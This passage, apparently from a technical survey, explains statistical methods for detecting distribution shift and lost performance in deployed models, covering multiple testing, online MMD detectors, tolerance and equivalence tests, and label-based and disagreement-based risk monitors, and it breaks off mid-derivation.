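When nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests at level α is 1 − (1 − α)^m. This is 64% for 20 tests at α = 0.05 and 31% for 365 daily tests at α = 0.001.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests to at most 5% by setting each test's level to 0.000137, which requires at least 7,299 permutations per test. In the earlier z-test with 1,000 points per sample, this stricter level reduces the daily detection rate for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations from 61% to 6%. If the shift persists and each day's test is independent, the average wait for an alarm grows from under two days to about 17 days.

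Daily tests that share a reference sample are not independent. If that sample is unusual, many later batches will look different from it, and the false alarms will cluster. The Bonferroni correction remains valid despite this dependence.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* simulated 30 days without drift. An MMD test at α = 0.05 raised an alarm on 0 to 0.4 of those days on average, depending on the batch size, when 1.5 would be expected. These low counts are less reassuring than they appear. They were identical at a stricter level of about 0.007 and fit that level much better, so both sets of runs may have used the stricter level. The batches were also random draws from the Adult Income census data, with no correlation within a day, and the detector almost never found the gradual change in age that the experiment later added.

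Searching for the time of a change is another form of repeated testing. In Song's simulations, a threshold meant for one fixed split of a sequence gave a type-I error of 30% to 51% when used to search over all possible splits. A permutation test can correct for this if the analyst repeats the whole search after each shuffle.

Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, use a threshold that needs no shuffling. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, it is

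√(1/m + 1/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))),

where m and n are the numbers of points before and after the split. They recommend a Bonferroni correction for the number of splits, but their formula divides the threshold by that number instead of dividing α. In a stream of 2,000 points split in the middle, the threshold at α = 0.05 is 0.154. Dividing α by the 1,999 possible splits raises it to 0.251, as it should. Dividing the threshold would lower it to 0.00008 and make a false alarm almost certain.

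### Online MMD detectors

For a monitor that runs indefinitely, the usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected time until an alarm when nothing changes. Independent daily tests at level α have an average run length of 1/α days, which is 20 days for α = 0.05 and 1,000 days for α = 0.001. Even with an average run length of 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm within the first 100 days is about 10%.

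A higher threshold increases the average run length, the average time between false alarms, but also the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) reports both for a clinical monitor that tracks a fairness gap between insurance groups rather than an MMD. Doubling the monitor's threshold raised the average run length from 10 to 52 windows of 1,200 patients. It also raised the average delay from 1.46 to 2.87 windows, so the degraded model scored about 1,700 more patients before an alarm.

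Online MMD detectors combine evidence over time. *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) describes the scan B-statistic, which compares the latest block of data with several reference blocks, averages the MMD² estimates and divides by their standard deviation. The block length matters because, as *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) explains, a long memory makes an estimate less noisy but slower to react.

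Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, avoid choosing a block length. After each new observation, their detector, Online RFF-MMD, compares the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on points with everything before them. It uses random Fourier features, like the faster MMD test described earlier, so each update takes little time even in a long stream. With n points so far, of which the last m form the recent group, it raises an alarm if

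√(m(n − m)/n) × MMD > λ

for any m. For independent observations, they prove that the average run length is at least γ if

λ = √2 + √(2 ln(4γ log₂(2γ))).

No knowledge of the distribution is necessary. For an average run length of 10,000 observations, λ is 6.56. After a long stable period, the detector then needs roughly 43/MMD² observations to detect a change. For the earlier harmful shift with an MMD² of 0.32, this is about 135 observations, although a single two-sample test would almost always detect it with 20 points per sample. Part of the difference comes from testing continuously and part from a cautious bound. For the harmless shift with an MMD² of 0.0011, the delay is about 39,000 observations.

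A threshold that rises slowly with n can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α. If η, the number of observations before the change, and the number of random features are both large enough, the detection delay is at most a constant times ln(2η/α)/MMD² with probability at least 1 − α. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun also prove that no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can achieve a much shorter delay in the worst case.

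In the experiments on Online RFF-MMD, the thresholds were set by simulation to give every detector the same average run length. Online RFF-MMD detected changes sooner on average than the scan B-statistic and two other kernel detectors, both when a normal distribution changed to another shape and when one handwritten digit changed to another. The scan B-statistic and one of the other two were slower even though they had 1,000 extra reference points.

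In simulations in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), two online MMD detectors, including the scan B-statistic, failed to control false alarms and missed a mean shift of 0.3 in two-dimensional normal data. A threshold from theory or simulated data therefore needs checking on the stream the detector will monitor.

For dependent streams, Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes*, analyse MMD-CUSUM, which adds up small differences over time. It computes the MMD between each new block and the reference sample, then updates a running score:

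s_t = max(0, s_(t−1)) + MMD_t − Δ.

It raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold b. The offset Δ is slightly larger than the MMD that noise alone produces, so the score tends to stay near zero until a change. If Δ is 0.10, b is 0.5 and the block MMD rises to an average of 0.20, the score grows by 0.10 per block and the alarm comes after about five blocks.

The proofs cover streams whose dependence fades over time. The delay grows in proportion to b, while the lower bound on the average run length grows exponentially if the dependence fades fast enough. In that case, doubling b roughly doubles the delay but squares the bound. The bounds contain unknown constants, so Chen and colleagues recommend using the reference data to simulate the stream before any change and choosing the smallest Δ that gives an acceptable average run length.

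An average run length describes only a stream that does not change. A harmless shift that persists will eventually trigger Online RFF-MMD, however long the test's average run length is. MMD-CUSUM can continue without an alarm during a harmless shift if the average block MMD stays below Δ, because the score then does not tend to grow. But an analyst who follows this tuning advice sets Δ according to the noise in the estimate rather than how much change the model can tolerate.

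## Testing for a tolerated distance instead of equality

With enough data, a test of the strict null raises an alarm on any change that its kernel can detect, however harmless. A tolerance null allows some change from the start:

distance(P, Q) ≤ ε.

The test rejects only if the data show that the distance is greater than ε. Setting ε to zero restores the strict null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. A Type-I error now means rejecting when the distance is ε or less, so if the harmless shifts a user expects have distances of at most ε, the significance level α also limits the rate of false alarms on them.

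In the earlier example, the mean of an input that the model ignores moves by 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose the user tolerates shifts of up to 0.2. With n points per sample and a linear kernel, a 5% test rejects if the two sample means differ by more than

0.2 + 1.645 √(2/n).

The table compares the rejection rates of this test and the strict test for the harmless shift of 0.1 and a harmful shift of 0.3.

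| Points per sample | Shift of 0.1, strict null | Shift of 0.1, tolerance null | Shift of 0.3, strict null | Shift of 0.3, tolerance null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.9% | 0.9% | 56% | 17% |
| 500 | 35.3% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 60.9% | below 0.1% | above 99.9% | 72% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | below 0.1% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

More data now reduce false alarms on the harmless shift. However, the test has less power against the harmful one, because it must show that the shift is greater than 0.2, not just zero.

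### Why shuffling gives the wrong threshold

The permutation test relies on the pooled points being exchangeable. Under a tolerance null, P and Q may differ, and shuffling then turns both samples into mixtures of P and Q. As Zhou and colleagues explain, the permuted values no longer describe the null hypothesis. These values show how the estimate behaves when the distributions are equal, so the permutation threshold shrinks towards zero as the samples grow. With 5,000 points and a shift of 0.1, a permutation test rejects the tolerance null 99.9% of the time, even though that null is true.

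Adding ε to the permutation threshold does not solve the problem. When P and Q differ, the noise in the MMD² estimate shrinks as 1/√n, but the permutation threshold shrinks as 1/n and soon becomes too small to cover that noise. If the true shift is exactly 0.2, this test has a type-I error rate of about 42% with 5,000 points, and the rate approaches 50% as the samples grow.

Shuffling still works for any points that are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Yang and colleagues use this in clinical trials that add control patients from an earlier trial. Those patients may differ slightly from the current controls, so the method shuffles only the current trial's patients, both treated and control, and leaves the earlier patients in place. If the treatment has no effect, this keeps the type-I error at or below α at any sample size.

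### A threshold from the normal limit

The normal limit from the earlier power formula supplies a valid threshold in large samples. When P and Q differ, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal around its true value, with standard error σ/√n. If the true value is ε, the estimate therefore exceeds

ε + 1.645 σ̂/√n

about 5% of the time, where σ̂ is an estimate of σ from the data. For another significance level, the analyst replaces 1.645 with the matching normal quantile.

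Under the null, false alarms are most likely when the distance is exactly ε, because a smaller distance makes a large estimate less likely. If the distance is zero, the estimate is degenerate and the normal limit does not apply. But the estimate is then close to zero, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance that it exceeds ε falls exponentially with the sample size.

This guarantee is weaker than the permutation test's, which holds at every sample size. It also requires independent points, so the correlations within a batch that make a permutation test unreliable would affect this test too.

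### Norm-adaptive MMD

Zhou and colleagues argue that plain MMD is a poor measure of closeness, because some pairs of distributions are easier to tell apart than others with the same MMD. They built mixtures of 30 normal distributions in 30 dimensions and kept MMD² at 0.005 while varying how similar the components' centres were under the kernel. In permutation tests with 50 points per sample, the median p-value fell as the squared norms ‖μ_P‖² and ‖μ_Q‖² of the mean embeddings rose.

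The squared norm ‖μ_P‖² is the average similarity of two independent draws from P, so it is large when P is concentrated. In these simulations, estimates of MMD² varied less by chance when the distributions were more concentrated, which made the same true MMD² easier to detect.

Norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD) divides by a term that shrinks as the norms grow:

NAMMD(P, Q) = MMD²(P, Q) / (4K − ‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_Q‖²).

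K is the similarity of a point to itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The result lies between 0 and 1. For the eight points 0, 1, …, 7 split into {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, the average similarity within each sample is 0.350. The paired estimate of MMD², from the discussion of the wild bootstrap, is 0.549. The estimated NAMMD is therefore

0.549 / (4 − 0.350 − 0.350) = 0.166.

The test rejects if this estimate exceeds ε plus the normal quantile times the estimate's standard error, as for plain MMD. Zhou and colleagues prove that the type-I error is at most α in the limit of large samples. Their standard error ignores the sampling noise in the denominator, which is correct only under an extra condition that they state in a footnote. The exact formula multiplies the missing term by ε, so the omission matters least when ε is small. In their simulations with 50 to 400 points, the type-I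 error stayed near 5% at several values of ε.

The adjustment is modest with a Gaussian kernel. The denominator always lies between 2 and 4, so NAMMD can rank two pairs of distributions in the opposite order from MMD² only if their MMD² values are within a factor of two of each other. The adjustment also makes the distance follow how easily a test can tell two distributions apart, which differs from how much a shift harms a model.

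### When the adjustment adds power

Zhou and colleagues compare the plain MMD test with the NAMMD test when a reference pair (P₁, Q₁) sets the tolerance and the tested pair (P₂, Q₂) is farther apart by both measures. Their theorem requires the tested pair to have the larger sum of squared norms. Under that condition, if the MMD test rejects, the NAMMD test also rejects with high probability. Over a certain range of sample sizes, the probability that only the NAMMD test rejects is at least 1/65.

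Testing NAMMD is equivalent to testing MMD² with the tolerance multiplied by D₂/D₁, where D₂ is the NAMMD denominator for the tested pair and D₁ is the denominator for the pair that sets the tolerance. If the tested pair is more concentrated, D₂ is smaller, which lowers the effective tolerance and makes a rejection more likely. If it is more spread out, the effective tolerance rises and plain MMD has higher power.

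In Zhou and colleagues' example, the reference distributions are normal with variances of 1.1 and 1.6, and the tested ones have variances of 0.5 and 1.0. With 300 points per sample, their formulas give a power of about 56% for plain MMD and 58% for NAMMD.

The gains on the benchmarks are similarly small. The table gives average power over five datasets. Both tests use the same kernel, and the tested pair's NAMMD exceeds the tolerance by 0.01.

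| Tolerance ε (in NAMMD) | Plain MMD | NAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 97.0% | 98.4% |

This setup may favour NAMMD slightly, because it fixes the gap between the pairs in NAMMD units. When each test used its own kernel, NAMMD's advantage was 3 to 4 percentage points.

In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the bandwidth affected power more than the norm adjustment did. They used pairs of normal distributions with means 0.2 apart. The variance was 0.3 in the reference pair and 0.1 in the tested pair, and each sample had 150 points. With the median bandwidth, power was 33% for plain MMD and 52% for NAMMD. With three tenths of that bandwidth, power was 90% and 92%, so the norm adjustment added little once the bandwidth was well chosen.

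Both MMD tests can be used on data such as images and patient records, which do not come from a short list of possible values. Most earlier closeness tests measure total variation distance between distributions on a finite set of values. Zhou and colleagues compared NAMMD with a total-variation test on distributions over only 50 values, where the older approach applies. At the smallest tolerance they tried, NAMMD had an average power of 93%, against 80% for the total-variation test.

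### How many points the test needs

Zhou and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees a rejection with probability at least 1 − υ:

n ≥ (2 z + √(9 ln(2/υ)))² / (NAMMD − ε)²,

where z is the normal quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05. For 90% power, υ is 0.1 and the numerator is (3.29 + 5.19)² ≈ 72. If the true NAMMD exceeds ε by 0.01, the bound is about 720,000 points per sample. For a gap of 0.1 it is about 7,200.

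The case studies below used far fewer points, 150 ImageNet images or 1,500 CIFAR-10 images. The bound is so large because it has to hold for every pair of distributions. It replaces the unknown standard deviation of the estimate with its largest possible value, 2, and adds a concentration inequality that is also built for the worst case. In the example with normal distributions, the standard deviation is only about 0.056. For a pair with that value, the normal approximation gives

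n ≈ ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.056 / 0.01)² ≈ 270

for a gap of 0.01. An analyst planning a monitor should therefore estimate the standard deviation from pilot data instead of using the bound. One part of the bound does carry over to practice: halving the gap quadruples the number of points needed.

### Choosing the tolerance

Zhou and colleagues recommend setting ε from a reference pair of distributions whose difference is known to be acceptable. Their example is an image classifier trained on ImageNet that also works well on another photo collection, Pascal VOC. The estimated NAMMD between the two collections becomes ε, and the test checks whether new data are farther from ImageNet than Pascal VOC is. A hospital could use two past periods with different patients in which the model worked equally well, as judged by the eventual outcomes.

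This method treats ε as known, although ε is estimated from the reference samples. If those samples are the same size as the tested ones and both estimates have the same standard error, the type-I error is about 12% instead of 5% when the tested pair is exactly as far apart as the reference pair. With ten times as many reference points, the error is about 6%.

Without a reference pair, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding controlled perturbations, such as random noise of increasing strength, to one distribution. The analyst then sets ε to the distance produced by the strongest perturbation that still counts as negligible. For laboratory values, noise the size of the machines' known measurement error would be a natural choice.

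In either case, the analyst has to use the same kernel and bandwidth for every pair, because a distance of 0.01 under one bandwidth may be 0.05 under another. Zhou and colleagues choose the kernel that best separates the reference pair, and describe the best choice for comparing several pairs as an open problem.

A tolerance can also absorb ordinary variation between batches, as a threshold calibrated on past batches does.

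### The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 case studies

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a dataset's distance from ImageNet reflects how badly a classifier does on it. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and four variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set collected in the same way as the original, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. They ran the tests on the network's features, with 150 images per sample. NAMMD had higher power than plain MMD, and they report that its results agreed with the ranking of the variants by accuracy gap.

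They define the accuracy gap as the absolute difference between the network's accuracy on ImageNet and on the variant. They report gaps of 0.529 for Sketch, 0.564 for R, 0.751 for V2 and 0.827 for A. The value for V2 is hard to believe, because it would mean that the network is right on at most 24.9% of V2, a test set made to resemble the original, and does better on drawings.

It is inconsistent with other numbers in the same paper. Zhou and colleagues also compute a confidence gap, the difference in the average probability that the network gives to the true label. They report a gap of 0.684 for V2 as a whole, but an average of only about 0.20 when they compute it separately for each of the 1,000 classes. If all classes are equally common, the overall gap cannot exceed the average of the class gaps. A mismatch in how the two datasets number their classes could produce such an error.

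The accuracy ranking puts V2 farther from ImageNet than the artistic renditions. If the network is in fact more accurate on V2 than on the renditions, a test that produces the same ranking ranks the less harmful shift as the more harmful one.

The type-I results do not depend on the accuracy figures. In the type-I experiments, the same variant served as both the reference and the tested data, so the true distance was exactly ε and a 5% test should reject about 5% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates for NAMMD.

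| Variant | 500 images | 1,000 images | 1,500 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 4.7% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 4.1% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.7% |

Plain MMD gave similar rates, from 3.0% to 5.4%. Both tests were well calibrated or slightly conservative at these sample sizes, which were all larger than the 150 images in the power comparison.

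Two more experiments give better evidence that distance can increase with harm. In the first, Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes by the confidence gap between ImageNet and V2, divided them into ten groups and used the fourth group as the reference. With 150 images, the test rejected about 5% of the time for groups with the same or a smaller gap, and more often for groups with a larger one. In the second, they altered CIFAR-10 images with adversarial attacks of ten strengths and used the fourth strength as the reference. With 1,500 images, the test distinguished the strengths effectively, again with higher power than plain MMD. Each experiment varied only the strength of a single kind of shift.

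### CIFAR-10.1 as a harmless shift

The acceptable distance depends on what the alarm is for. *USAD* describes a detector of adversarial attacks and treats CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set, as a harmless shift. The detector combines two statistics. The first compares how widely a network's features spread in the two samples. The second adds random noise to each image, computes the covariance of the resulting features, and compares the mean embeddings of these covariances, so it is a form of MMD applied to covariances instead of features. With 100 reference images and batches of 50, the first statistic flagged 9.8% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and the second flagged 7.8%. Both flagged every batch of attacked images.

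Even with thresholds high enough that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, the detection rate for the attacks was at least 99.5%. *USAD* presents this as a reason to replace the strict null with a tolerance null, but leaves a formal test for future work.

In their 14-dataset comparison, Nguyen and colleagues count the same shift as harmful because accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points. The two verdicts are compatible because they suit different purposes. CIFAR-10.1 contains no attacks, so an alarm about it is false for someone trying to detect attackers. But someone checking whether the classifier still works needs that alarm, and a tolerance set to accept CIFAR-10.1 would suppress it.

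### Making "too far apart" the null

When a tolerance test does not reject, P and Q may still be more than θ apart, because the samples may be too small to detect the difference. An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. Its null is that the distance is at least θ, so rejecting it supports the claim that the distance is less than θ.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What α limits |
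|---|---|---|
| P = Q | The distributions differ | Alarms when nothing has changed |
| Distance at most ε | The distance exceeds the tolerance | Alarms on tolerated shifts |
| Distance at least θ | The distributions are close | All-clears for shifts of θ or more |

Yang and colleagues use an equivalence test to decide whether control patients from an earlier trial are similar enough to add to a new one. Testing the null hypothesis that the two groups have exactly the same distribution would be unsafe here, because with few patients the test would rarely reject, and very different groups would be combined.

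They take their test from *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). Let P̂ and Q̂ be the two samples, each treated as a distribution. MMD is a distance, so the direct route from P to Q cannot be longer than the route through the samples:

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P̂) + MMD(P̂, Q̂) + MMD(Q̂, Q).

Let S be the sampling error, which is the sum of the first and last terms on the right. If MMD(P, Q) is at least θ, then θ − MMD(P̂, Q̂) is at most S. We therefore conclude that the distributions are close only if θ − MMD(P̂, Q̂) exceeds the 95th percentile of S.

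The analyst estimates this percentile with a bootstrap. They resample each of the two samples with replacement, compute the MMD between each resample and its original sample, and add the two values. Repeating this many times gives an approximate distribution of S. Unlike shuffling, the procedure never mixes the two samples, so it works when P and Q differ. In large samples, the chance of wrongly declaring closeness is at most α.

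The same inequality gives a test that rejects the tolerance null if MMD(P̂, Q̂) − ε exceeds the percentile of S. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* notes that the same bootstrap threshold is valid in both directions for a related test that compares one sample with a known distribution.

Equivalence tests need either a lot of data or a wide margin. In the simple comparison of means with θ = 0.2, a test at the 5% level needs at least 136 points per sample to show that the true means differ by less than θ, even if the two sample means are identical. With 1,000 points per sample, it does so about 72% of the time when the true shift is 0.1.

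The main simulations by Yang and colleagues used 50 current and 100 earlier patients, with θ = 0.4. For normal data with a bandwidth of one standard deviation, an MMD of 0.4 corresponds to a mean shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. Even with this wide margin, when the means differed by 0.2 (an MMD of about 0.09), the test declared closeness in only 64% to 69% of runs at that bandwidth.

Yang and colleagues advise choosing a small θ before seeing the results, because adjusting it afterwards can raise the type-I error. With a small θ, a hospital that has a few hundred new patients a week would seldom get an all-clear, because such a small batch can prove little. If the hospital treated every missing all-clear as an alarm, the test would not reduce the number of alarms.

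### Allowing for corrupted points

A test can also tolerate a limited number of bad records instead of a distance. Suppose P = Q, but faulty sensors or an attacker may have replaced up to r of the observed points with arbitrary values. Schrab and Kim designed permutation tests that keep their type-I error at or below α in this situation.

A test can tolerate a set number of replaced points, r, because each one can change the MMD only slightly. With a Gaussian kernel, two feature vectors are never more than √2 apart. Replacing one point in samples of n therefore changes the biased estimate of MMD (not squared) by at most √2/n, and replacing r points changes it by at most r√2/n. The permutation threshold can change by up to the same amount. Adding 2r√2/n to the threshold therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level after any r replacements. This guarantee holds at every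 sample size because the original points are exchangeable.

With 1,000 points per sample and r = 50, the threshold for MMD rises by 0.14. For standard normal data and a bandwidth of 1, the mean would then have to shift by roughly 0.4 standard deviations for the test to reject half the time.

Such a test can also tolerate some harmless shifts. Moving the mean of a normal variable by 0.1 standard deviations has the same effect on its distribution as replacing about 4% of the points, so a test with a 5% budget would usually tolerate it in large samples. But the budget counts replacements that the model handles well the same as those on which it fails.

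### When a small distance does large harm

The main objection to every test in this section is that a tolerance protects the user only if shifts within it do little harm, and MMD does not guarantee this.

If a model has an error rate of 85% on a rare group of patients and 5% on all others, a rise of five percentage points in the group's share of patients raises the overall error rate by four percentage points. The MMD between the patient distributions before and after this change is 0.05 times the MMD between the group and the other patients. That second MMD is at most √2 for a Gaussian kernel, so the MMD² between the distributions before and after is at most 0.005.

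By comparison, when the proportions of the two round classes reverse from 70:30 to 30:70, MMD² with a bandwidth of 1 is about 0.099, but the accuracy of the classifier with its boundary at zero does not change. Measured by MMD², this harmless shift is at least 20 times as large as the harmful one, so a tolerance wide enough to allow it would also allow the harmful shift if both could occur for the same model. NAMMD does not solve this problem, because it is about 0.028 for the harmless shift and at most 0.0025 for the harmful one.

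There is a condition under which a small MMD does guarantee a small loss. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x, and suppose that this function stays the same after the shift. If e belongs to the kernel's function space H and has norm B, the definition of MMD as the largest difference in means gives

loss of accuracy ≤ B × MMD(P, Q).

A user who accepts a loss of τ could then safely set the tolerance for MMD at τ/B. But B is hard to find without labels for the new data. B can also be very large when errors are concentrated in a small region, and if the error probability jumps at a sharp boundary, e does not belong to a Gaussian kernel's H.

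Even in a favourable case, the safe tolerance is small. If the errors form a smooth bump with the same width as the kernel and a height of 0.8, then B = 0.8, and a margin of three percentage points gives a tolerance of 0.0375 for MMD, or 0.0014 for MMD². This would allow the harmless shift of 0.1 in the ignored input, whose MMD² is 0.0011, but not the harmless reversal of the class proportions. The bound also fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes, since the loss can then be large even when the MMD is zero.

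A tolerance chosen from a reference pair is therefore easiest to justify when future shifts are of the same kind as the reference and differ mainly in strength, as in the experiment with adversarial changes. A hospital that sets ε from past seasonal changes has good reason to ignore another seasonal change of similar size, but not an equally distant shift towards a group of patients that was rare in the model's training data.

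## Testing for lost performance instead of changed data

A test can avoid relying on distance altogether if its null hypothesis is about the model's performance. The risk of a model is its expected loss, for example its error rate. Let R_P be the risk on the reference distribution and R_Q the risk on the deployment distribution. The null hypothesis is

R_Q ≤ R_P + τ,

where τ is the largest increase that the user accepts. This is the earlier definition of a harmless shift, written in terms of loss. A limit on the type-I error of such a test is therefore also a limit on its false-alarm rate on harmless shifts. The difficulty is that estimating R_Q takes either labels for the new data or an assumption that replaces them.

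### Monitoring with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume only that the loss is bounded and the labelled points are independent. Their monitor works as follows.

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on R_P from labelled reference data. The probability that U is too low is at most δ_P.
2. After each new label, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the average risk over the t deployment points so far. These bounds hold at all times at once, so the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most δ_Q.
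3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + τ.

Suppose the shift is harmless. If both bounds hold, then at every time t

L_t ≤ R_Q ≤ R_P + τ ≤ U + τ,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds fails, which has probability at most δ_P + δ_Q. With 0.025 for each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs and however far the inputs move. The α of an MMD test applies to a single test and only when P = Q.

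One of their simulations uses the two round classes from earlier, but with centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so they overlap. Class 1 makes up 25% of the reference data. The best classifier for this mix misclassifies 32.6% of class 1 and 6.1% of class 0, or 12.7% overall. With a margin of five percentage points, the share of class 1 can rise to 44% before the shift becomes harmful, while a fall in that share lowers the error rate.

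With 1,000 labelled reference points, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk. The monitor then raises an alarm only if there is evidence that the error rate exceeds about 20.2%, which corresponds to a class 1 share of 53%. A shift to a share between 44% and 53% is harmful, but the monitor will usually miss it, however many deployment labels it receives. Only more reference labels would narrow this range of missed shifts.

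Podkopaev and Ramdas also monitored a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a margin of ten percentage points. Moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, but motion blur and added zigzag lines were not, although they look more severe to a person. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set missed the right one. Only the strongest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

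The guarantee covers data that drift gradually, because L_t bounds the average risk so far. But an average responds slowly to late changes. If a model errs on 5% of its first 10,000 patients and on 20% after that, the average error rate reaches 10% only after another 5,000 patients. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. The average run length without a harmful change is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the error level of each test, but the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) instead compares confidence intervals built forwards from the first observation with intervals built backwards from the latest one, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap.

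### A few labels and many predictions

Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to predict the missing labels. Comparing the deployed model's output with a predicted label gives a predicted loss. The risk estimate for each batch is

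average true loss on labelled points + η × (average predicted loss on unlabelled points − average predicted loss on labelled points).

The number η sets how much weight the second model's predictions get. Suppose the deployed model errs on 13% of 100 labelled patients. Using the second model's predictions as labels gives an error rate of 10% on those patients and 12% on 1,500 unlabelled ones. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 13% + (12% − 10%) = 15%.

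If the labelled and unlabelled points come from the same distribution, the difference in brackets averages to zero. The estimate is then unbiased even if the second model is bad, provided that η was fixed before the batch arrived. The same alarm rule therefore keeps its limit on false alarms. But the labelled points must be a random sample, and a hospital's first labels are not a random sample if it learns of deaths sooner than survivals.

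The gain in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between true and predicted loss. With n labelled and N unlabelled points and the best η, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

times the variance from labels alone. With 15 unlabelled points per label, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 60%. If the predictions carry no information, the best η is zero and the method uses only the labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from earlier batches.

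In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled points. In the first, noise in photographs gradually increased, and the true risk passed the allowed level at step 600. The monitor that combined labelled and unlabelled data raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its risk passed the allowed level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

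These savings of 30 to 40 labels are modest, but they grow with the quality of the second model. On the question-answering task, the average alarm time fell from step 509 with the weakest labelling model to step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm time with the weakest model was step 528, almost no improvement on using labels alone. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a monitor with a 5% limit would take longer.

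### How disagreement monitors work

Without deployment labels, a monitor has to detect errors indirectly. Disagreement monitors look for alternative models that are about as accurate as the deployed one on reference data but give different answers on the new data. If such models are easy to find, the reference data do not determine the right answers on the new data.

Detectron, from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, searches for these models by training them.

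1. Train a new classifier to predict the correct labels on the original training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new batch. For a batch of n points, each disagreement has weight 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the whole batch is worth less than one more correct answer on the training data.
2. Remove the points on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another on the rest. Continue for up to five classifiers, stopping the training of any whose accuracy on held-out reference data drops too far.
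3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed.
4. Do the same with many batches of unseen reference data, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is above their 95th percentile.

A variant uses entropy to compare how uncertain the combined classifiers are on the new and reference data. Both versions need the training data after deployment and new training runs for every batch.

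D3M, from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replaces the training with sampling. Nguyen and colleagues give the deployed network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over the class scores for each input. The average prediction is the model's answer. For each batch, D3M draws many alternative sets of answers, records the highest rate at which any set differs from the model's own, and compares that rate with rates from held-out reference batches. Because D3M draws the alternative answers from the predicted probabilities, they often differ from the model's answer when it is uncertain, but rarely when it is confidently wrong.

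The table gives detection rates on three shifts known to reduce accuracy.

| Shift and batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Heart Disease, 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| UCI Heart Disease, 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17, 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Camelyon17, 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |

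Detectron's results are at α = 0.05 and D3M's are at α = 0.10, which favours D3M. The D3M paper's rates for competing methods, including the deep-kernel MMD results given earlier, are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published at α = 0.05, so the chance level for those MMD results is probably 5%, not 10%. D3M's rate on heart disease also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points when tested with 50 patients.

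CALD, from *When to Trust a PFN* by Nguyen and colleagues, sets aside some labelled reference rows, called anchors, and records the model's predictions on the new batch. It then fine-tunes only the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps, rewarding correct answers on the anchors and contradictions of the recorded predictions on the new batch. CALD raises an alarm if the final loss on the anchors is unusually low compared with runs on reference batches.

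A low loss is the warning sign because of how the two goals interact. Let g_a be the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e the gradient of the disagreement loss and s the step size. One step changes the anchor loss by approximately

−s ‖g_a‖² − s ⟨g_a, g_e⟩.

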